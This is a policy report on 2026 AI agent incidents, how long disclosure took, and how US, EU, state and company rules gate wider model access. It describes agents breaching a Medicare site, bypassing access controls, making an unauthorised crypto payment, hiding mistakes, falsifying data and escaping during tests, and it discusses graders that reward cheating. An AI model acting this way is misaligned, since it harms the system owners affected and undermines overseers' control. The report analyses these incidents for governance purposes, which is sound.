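OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed.

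The agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, breached the site on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had obtained patients' records or personal information.

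The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for public tips, which they checked once a day. They began checking the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

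OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach, and the agency confirmed the flaw on day 88. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and at least 29 more before it told the agency. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. The second depends on the company's decisions, so OpenAI could have shortened it without new technology.

The review also shows why developers need to keep old records. In August, OpenAI could find what an agent had done in June because it still had the logs. Anthropic normally keeps customers' conversations with Mythos-class models for only 30 days, so if a similar failure occurred in one and nobody suspected anything for eight weeks, the record might no longer exist. Keeping conversations longer would help investigators but would reduce customers' privacy.

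### OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents

OpenAI started publishing such cases regularly in September 2026, after safety researchers and journalists had revealed some of them. In one case, its agents had turned a German wiki page into a message board. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The first six reports covered false data, attempts to hide mistakes and unauthorised communication between agents.

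By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June, and that months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public. In one case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. It did so on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to its first approved customers. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, after the model had been on general sale for about two months.

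The newest case on the list dates from 6 October, and OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. Detection may have become much faster. Forlini reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all evaluations and to all training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But a list published in October can include an October failure only if someone found it quickly, so the delays for recent cases will always look short until slower discoveries are added.

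OpenAI also aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, can take longer. These deadlines apply only once an employee has flagged a case, so they don't limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. They are also voluntary. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice, which gives companies between five and fifteen days to report some serious incidents to regulators.

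A fault found late can also spread to later models. In another case on OpenAI's list, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader meant to judge the agent's work didn't consistently flag this behaviour. If graders reward cheating during training, models learn to cheat more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this may have helped cause the Hugging Face break-in. The longer such a grader error goes uncorrected, the more new models a developer may train with it.

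### What other developers can learn

Companies can avoid repeating another company's failure only if they know enough about it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This distribution probably reflects which companies publish their failures more than which companies have them. METR also found that the public material often contained so little information that it was hard to judge how serious a case was.

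*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of an agent's activity, the system around it and the tools it used, and make them available to investigators. METR argued for much broader access after investigating the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It said independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Such an investigation takes time, so METR also suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts quickly, according to The Decoder. A competitor deciding whether to restrict its own agents could use those facts long before anyone finds the underlying cause.

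### The backlog of software repairs

The delay before a repair matters just as much when an AI model finds a flaw in someone else's software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such flaws that its models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

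Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded repair seven months after Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. At the same average pace, maintainers would need about 13 years to repair the rest. It will probably take less time, because many of the reports may be recent, maintainers may speed up and the ledger may not include every repair. The counts also don't show how long each flaw has gone unrepaired or how dangerous it is. But Services Australia took five days just to confirm one flaw in its own website, and the maintainers of widely used software may receive many reports at once.

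A repair doesn't protect users until they install it, and attackers can use models such as GLM-5.3 to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Defenders therefore have to find flaws, repair them, and get the repairs installed in the months between a restricted release and the arrival of a comparable open-weight model.

### How the delays compare with the time between price cuts

The table counts days from each failure or, for GPT-4o and Fable 5, from the release.

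| Case | Starting date | Noticed | Stopped or repaired | Affected party or public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | within 3 days | withdrawal began on day 3 | by day 4 |
| Fable 5 bypass | 9 June 2026 | by day 2 | withdrawn on day 3, restored with a new classifier on day 22 | day 3 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | day 8, by OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests on day 8 | day 10 |
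| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | by day 54 | repair under way by day 87 | day 83 |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | between days 67 and 96 | – | about day 110 |

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took between 21 and 45 days to follow a flagship with a much cheaper model that came close to it in ordinary work. OpenAI made its main cuts to input and output prices on 30 July, 21 August, 22 September and 17 November, which were 22, 32 and 56 days apart. Once outsiders had noticed a failure, both companies could stop it well before the next price cut. Fable 5's new classifier took about as long as the shortest gap between cuts. The full report on the Hugging Face break-in took longer than most of the gaps, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna nearly four weeks before publishing it.

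The failures that outsiders couldn't see lasted through several price changes. Between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the company released GPT-5.6 to the public, cut Luna's price, cut Sol's price and launched GPT-6 Astra. The agent in the breach was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so those models didn't necessarily have the same fault. The cryptocurrency payment is more directly relevant because it involved the Sol family. OpenAI didn't yet know about the payment when it cut Sol's price on 21 August.

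## What current rules require before access widens

Some failures stay hidden through several price changes, so a developer can't wait for all of them to appear before it widens access. A rule can protect time for testing only if it requires someone to produce evidence before more people get a model. US federal arrangements are voluntary, and the main state laws require disclosure but give no one the power to stop a release. The European Union's regulator, by contrast, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Nearly all of these rules apply when a model is new or has changed, and few apply when an existing model reaches many more people.

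### Early access for the US government

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the early review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify by comparing their hacking ability with a classified threshold. The definition does not include biological risks or a model's tendency to act without permission.

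A participating developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Because this period comes before a restricted release, the time between the start of government access and the public launch can be longer than 30 days. For Claude Mythos Preview, a full 30-day period would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after the model entered internal use, and would not have delayed the release to partners on 7 April. The wording leaves unclear when the period should end if a developer skips the partner stage and sells straight to the public.

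Thirty days is about 21 business days, slightly more than the 20 in the EU's code of practice. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that offers the government three days also complies.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Agencies can share their assessments with the developer and help it choose the trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials have other ways to apply pressure, as they showed with the staggered release of GPT-5.6 and the export controls on Fable 5. Neither action was based on a published standard that a company could have prepared for.

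The agencies finished the framework in early August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies but did not publish it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in June that classification could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy campaign group, urged the president in a coalition letter to release the framework.

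There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. That doesn't justify secrecy about ordinary procedure, such as whether an updated model needs a second review. The secrecy also hides how the framework deals with cheap models. If the NSA keeps the threshold fixed, models in lower price tiers will eventually cross it, and the number of reviews will grow. If the NSA raises the threshold to keep the work manageable, cheaper models could reach a level of ability that used to require review but no longer does.

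### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

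On 3 December the White House published a timetable for the accord, which until then had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| What each company has promised | Due date |
|---|---|
| A staff team that keeps watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
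| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal rules that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, as a goal | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish anything by a set date. Their task is to assess a company's controls, which may not involve testing any particular model before release. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reached the public between the signing and the first deadline. If the companies keep up that pace, an annual audit would cover several generations of models that customers already have.

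The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that an auditor might judge controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from strict accreditation rules, but the accord does leave this gap. For example, a narrow audit could omit the effect of a sudden rise in use and still produce a favourable report.

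If an audit goes badly, the company is supposed to fix the problem under its board's supervision, but it has not promised to pause sales in the meantime. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". People who are harmed can still sue, as some have over the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the damage has occurred.

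### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

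The number of users matters in one part of the law, which lets the Commission put a model in the systemic-risk category even if it is below the computing threshold. The factors the Commission should weigh, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of registered end users and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but they do not include price.

Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it first puts a model on the EU market. The company identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it has set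 in advance. Independent evaluators normally take part. The company then sends a Model Report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must strengthen the safeguards, restrict access, or keep the model off the market.

An update does not automatically start this process again. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same large training run as one model. Under the code, a new full assessment is due when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

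- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially raised the model's abilities
- people use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests were wrong

If the company has deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time to finish. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

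The code allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions does not need independent evaluators. This exception could save a lot of testing time when a company releases a smaller version of its flagship. But a small model can score below the flagship on every benchmark and still fail the last condition because it refuses fewer dangerous requests, so a company that looks only at benchmarks would apply the exception too often.

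Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company still assesses its own model first and does not need the Commission's approval before release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

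A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". In that report, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum testing period. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

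*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so California lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later policy without delaying action until that evidence is complete. The law is therefore useful for learning from releases but places only weak conditions on them. A company can still launch after an alarming test result, provided it discloses the result and follows its own framework.

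The duty to follow the framework may be the law's strongest part. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. If a company wrote that it would run new safety tests whenever its number of users doubled, the attorney general could enforce that promise. The law also leaves it to each company to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, which gives companies an incentive to promise little.

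New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to publish frameworks and transparency reports for new or substantially modified models. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Ziosi notes that Illinois has also followed California's model.

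### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering a change in access. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI was rewriting in the summer of 2026, applies to new frontier models and to smaller ones with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding significant new features.

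For each release that the framework covers, OpenAI's staff report on the model's abilities and, where needed, its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework sets no minimum period for this review. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, though it has promised to say so publicly.

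The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of a model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". If a model reaches a dangerous threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. A governance committee must find the safety case adequate before general release.

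Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must explain how that model changes the analysis, usually in the system card. Anthropic also gave up its earlier promise to stop, whatever its competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell short. Unlike reviews triggered by a release, regular reports can account for slow changes in use even when no single release seems important enough to examine.

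### Does a price cut or a free tier require a new assessment?

Suppose a company cuts the price of a released model by 80%, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna three weeks after its public launch, or makes it available to free users. The model's weights, safeguards and refusals stay the same. The table shows how each rule applies to this case.

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | 80% price cut | Move to free tier |
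|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A covered model "under development" | No | No |
| White House Accord | No release trigger, only continuous controls | No | No |
| EU code | Acceptance of the risks "materially undermined" | Possibly | Possibly |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified model | No | No |
| OpenAI | A "significant change in the deployment conditions" | Possibly | Possibly |
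| Google DeepMind | New capabilities or better performance | No | No |
| Anthropic | The next regular report, or a much more capable model | Not immediately | Not immediately |

The EU code offers the best argument for a new assessment. It requires signatories to run quick tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose, and it suggests defining those points by measures such as "user access" and "inference compute". It also lists the number of users as a factor that can add to systemic risk. A company could set a trigger at every doubling of users, for example. But if it chose only dates and training stages, a price cut would not trigger a test under this clause.

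A full reassessment would depend on how the company had justified the release. Suppose a model handles *V* sessions a day, a share *m* of them come from people seeking serious harm, and each of those succeeds with probability *q*. The expected number of harmful successes per day is

*V* × *m* × *q*

Tests before release mostly measure *q*. A price cut doesn't change *q*, but it can raise *V*, and it may raise *m* if the old price was keeping some attackers away. If use grew fivefold with *m* unchanged, so would the expected number of successes, just as if the safeguards had become five times easier to defeat. A company would have to reassess a model whose safeguards had weakened that much, but under the code it can treat the same increase in expected successes from higher use as immaterial unless its original case depended on the number of users.

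Even if the company accepted that a reassessment was due, it might not have to finish it before cutting the price. The pre-release deadline applies to deliberate changes to the model, and a price cut doesn't change the model. The six-monthly update might not be required either, because a company can skip it when the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness. Opening a model to free users changes who can reach it and how easily a banned person can return with a new account, so it changes deployment conditions in the ordinary sense. But the clause's examples all concern what users can do with the model, and none mentions how many users there are or what they pay. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it may have judged that its 9 July reports still applied, and the framework allows that judgement.

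The state laws also require little when a company moves from a restricted release to broad access, a much larger step than a price cut. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once a company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A model that approved customers use for their own work has already been deployed, so the company doesn't have to publish a second transparency report when it opens the same version to the public. In the EU, a full assessment is due when the model first goes on the European market. That would be at the preview if it included European customers, or at the later European launch if the preview was limited to American organisations.

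### How open-weight models fare

Although a developer can't recall published weights, the rules mostly treat open-weight and closed models alike, and some fit open weights badly.

The executive order lets developers choose to give the government early access to their models, but section 3(c) rules out requiring permission for "publication" or sale. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model, and neither company signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, did sign, but they can't monitor copies of their models running on other people's computers.

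The EU is stricter. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe has the same basic duties as OpenAI. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, which would remove it from official download pages and commercial hosts but not from computers that already have a copy.

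Computing thresholds may also miss open-weight models that catch up with much less computation. If a follower needs only an eleventh of the leader's training computation, as Epoch AI roughly estimated for Kimi K2.5 relative to GPT-5, it would cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the leader had used more than 1.1 × 10²⁷, and the EU's only if the leader had used more than 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Commission can still designate a model below the EU threshold based on its abilities or users. SB 53 has no similar provision, and its revenue test also exempts small developers from the heaviest duties, however capable their models are.

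Of the company frameworks, OpenAI's is the clearest about published weights, because it lists publishing an existing model's weights as an example of a change that can require new reports. No company framework covers later price changes. Any hosting business can offer a published model at 80% less than its rivals, or for free, without consulting the developer. Under the EU's guidelines, a business that modifies a model counts as the provider of the modified model only if the change is substantial, which usually means that it took more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A host that only runs the model more cheaply would not meet that test.

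## Proposals to make wider access depend on evidence

No rule in force clearly requires a company to produce new evidence before it cuts a price or opens a free tier. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to make wider access, or building stronger models, depend on evidence. Very few of these proposals mention price, though with small changes some would cover price cuts.

### Limits on access and limits on capability

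An access limit controls who can use an existing model, while a capability limit controls whether a company may build a stronger one. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level.

Freezing AI ability and limiting access would affect cheap models differently. Suppose an agreement had frozen ability at the level of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly weaker than Astra, so OpenAI could still have released it 26 days later at a fifth of the price. The freeze would have helped only indirectly, by giving testers fewer new flagships to examine. An access limit could have delayed Sol's release, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests.

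The table sets out the main proposals, along with two steps that Anthropic has already taken.

| Proposal | What someone measures | Who judges | What a pass allows | What a failure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Whether evidence supports a written claim of safety | A company committee or a regulator | Use in the setting the case describes | Release in that setting |
| Differential access | How much an ability helps attackers and defenders | Usually the developer | Access for a wider group | Access beyond trusted defenders |
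| Adaptation buffer | How far defences have progressed | Nobody in particular | – | Nothing by itself |
| Deployment corrections | Misuse and incidents after release | The developer's response team | Continued access | Some or all use of the model |
| Anthropic's release pause | How well misuse classifiers work | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | The same releases |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Days since training ended | Anthropic | Use of the model to improve its successors | That use, for 14 days |
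| Perplexity limit | Skill at predicting text, and progress in monitoring AI | Not settled | Training beyond the limit | Training of stronger models |

### Safety cases

A safety case, the structured argument that Google DeepMind requires for its most dangerous models, covers a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in dangerous industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases for the regulator to accept, whereas Google DeepMind judges its own.

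The writer starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For a model that is good at hacking, the broad claim might be that public release won't noticeably increase successful attacks on hospitals. The company could argue that the model can't do the necessary work, which would require tests without safeguards and good reason to think the testers got the model's best performance. Or it could accept that the model can do the work and argue that the safeguards stop almost everyone who tries to misuse it. It would then need test attacks on the finished product, an estimate of how many people will try, and evidence that it can catch those who get through.

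How many people will attempt an attack, and how often, depends partly on price. A careful company would write its estimate into the safety case as an assumption, for example that an attack session costs at least $1 and that the model handles at most 100 million sessions a day. A large price cut would make that assumption false, and the company would have to argue the case again even though the model hadn't changed.

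The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses its claims, so a committee can check every step of the argument and still miss a danger that nobody wrote down. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a concrete number.

### Serving defenders first and using the time

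Differential access gives defenders an ability earlier than other people, or a stronger version of it. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described three degrees of strictness for applying this approach to hacking. Where an ability offers attackers little, the developer promotes it widely and helps defenders adopt it. Where the danger is greater, the developer manages access through tiers. For the most dangerous abilities, it denies access by default but considers exceptions for trusted defenders. Project Glasswing and the trusted access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same logic.

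To work as an evidence gate, differential access also needs a condition for admitting the next group. Elapsed time is a poor condition because defenders may not have used it. A better one would be the share of known flaws that software companies have repaired. By that measure, the head start from Mythos Preview achieved little in its first seven months. By the end of that period, maintainers had recorded repairs for only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger.

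Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that once a leading developer has shown an ability is possible, the cost of reproducing it falls, so attempts to keep it from everyone else need ever more intrusive controls and eventually fail. She proposed using the time before the ability spreads, which she called an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. For biology, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and for hacking, software companies could repair old code.

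An adaptation buffer is preparation time with a plan for using it. It doesn't limit access by itself, and it can end without anyone showing that the defences are ready. Its advantage is that it accounts for open-weight models, since no company can stop its rivals from releasing them. A government could combine it with an access limit by listing the defences it wants and asking the leading developers to keep a dangerous ability restricted until those defences exist or a model without safeguards has an equivalent ability.

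### Restricting or withdrawing a released model

O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers prepare for finding out that a model already on sale is dangerous. In their process, adapted from how companies respond to cyberattacks, the developer prepares a plan, monitors the model, acts when something goes wrong, and then repairs the fault and reviews what happened. The possible actions, which they called deployment corrections, include blocking particular users, limiting how often customers can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They also advised developers to warn business customers that such restrictions might come, so that a sudden loss of service does less damage.

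The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows why a developer needs options milder than withdrawal. If the company had already tested a way to switch off coding help, or to restrict only new accounts, it and officials might have agreed on one of those measures before the shutdown. Export controls based on nationality would still have been hard to satisfy.

Of the measures in these plans, limits on how often customters can use a model come closest to restricting price cuts. A cap on each account can prevent a price cut from increasing an attacker's number of attempts, as long as the attacker can't easily open more accounts. The EU code's trigger points also come close, but they lead to quick tests without delaying the price cut.

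### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow both the development and release of stronger models. He gave two main reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the creation of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet.

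The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order. First, companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

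Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. These evaluators would also be well suited to a rule that makes wider access to cheap models depend on evidence, because they would already work inside the company and could see a launch or price cut coming and read test results as they arrive. Outside testers now have to wait for the company to grant them access to each model, often for only a few days.

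In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would move testing earlier, to the stage at which the Hugging Face agents escaped. A price cut wouldn't require an assessment, and a cheaper model that doesn't advance the frontier might not either.

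Anthropic has taken several steps in this direction on its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches. Of the measures announced in late 2026, this pause comes closest to making access depend on evidence in practice. Its value depends on how good the classifiers must become, which Anthropic decides for now.

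The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days. A 14-day wait is about a fifth of the shorter interval, while a 60- to 90-day wait would cover most or all of it. Even the longer wait wouldn't stop research, because staff could keep using the previous model.

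### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a capability limit based on a single measurement. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested it on 22 November. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on capability limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

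The measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token after reading everything before it. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better prediction.

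According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms and average over tokens, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, and the range Pachocki describes is near 50%. Small changes in this measure can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

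*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a procedure in which companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company commits not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. A company that reaches a limit must therefore stop and show progress in monitoring before it continues. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki didn't name anyone to judge whether a company had reached a milestone.

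Perplexity has advantages over other measures. Many benchmarks have become too easy, but Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up well as a sign of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a much better measure than the amount of computation, because much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

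#### Why Kaplan considers it incomplete

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

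Lorica adds that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss. The record score on Epoch AI's similar index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate the 22 points between the two models would represent about a year and a half of progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, since companies under a cap would put much more effort into the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman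 AI researcher.

Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Any auditor would notice this trick, but it would be harder to judge a company that had changed how it divides text into tokens or had started training models to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability.

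A third problem is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a higher risk of misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measures of AI's share of research, oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

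Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because companies could improve a standard once they had one. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, and that models' abilities would jump when it ended. They see a similar risk in delayed releases, where companies build up abilities that the public doesn't have. This is a reason to prefer many short holds on access over one long one. If a company held back three models for testing and then released them together, defenders would face all the new abilities at once.

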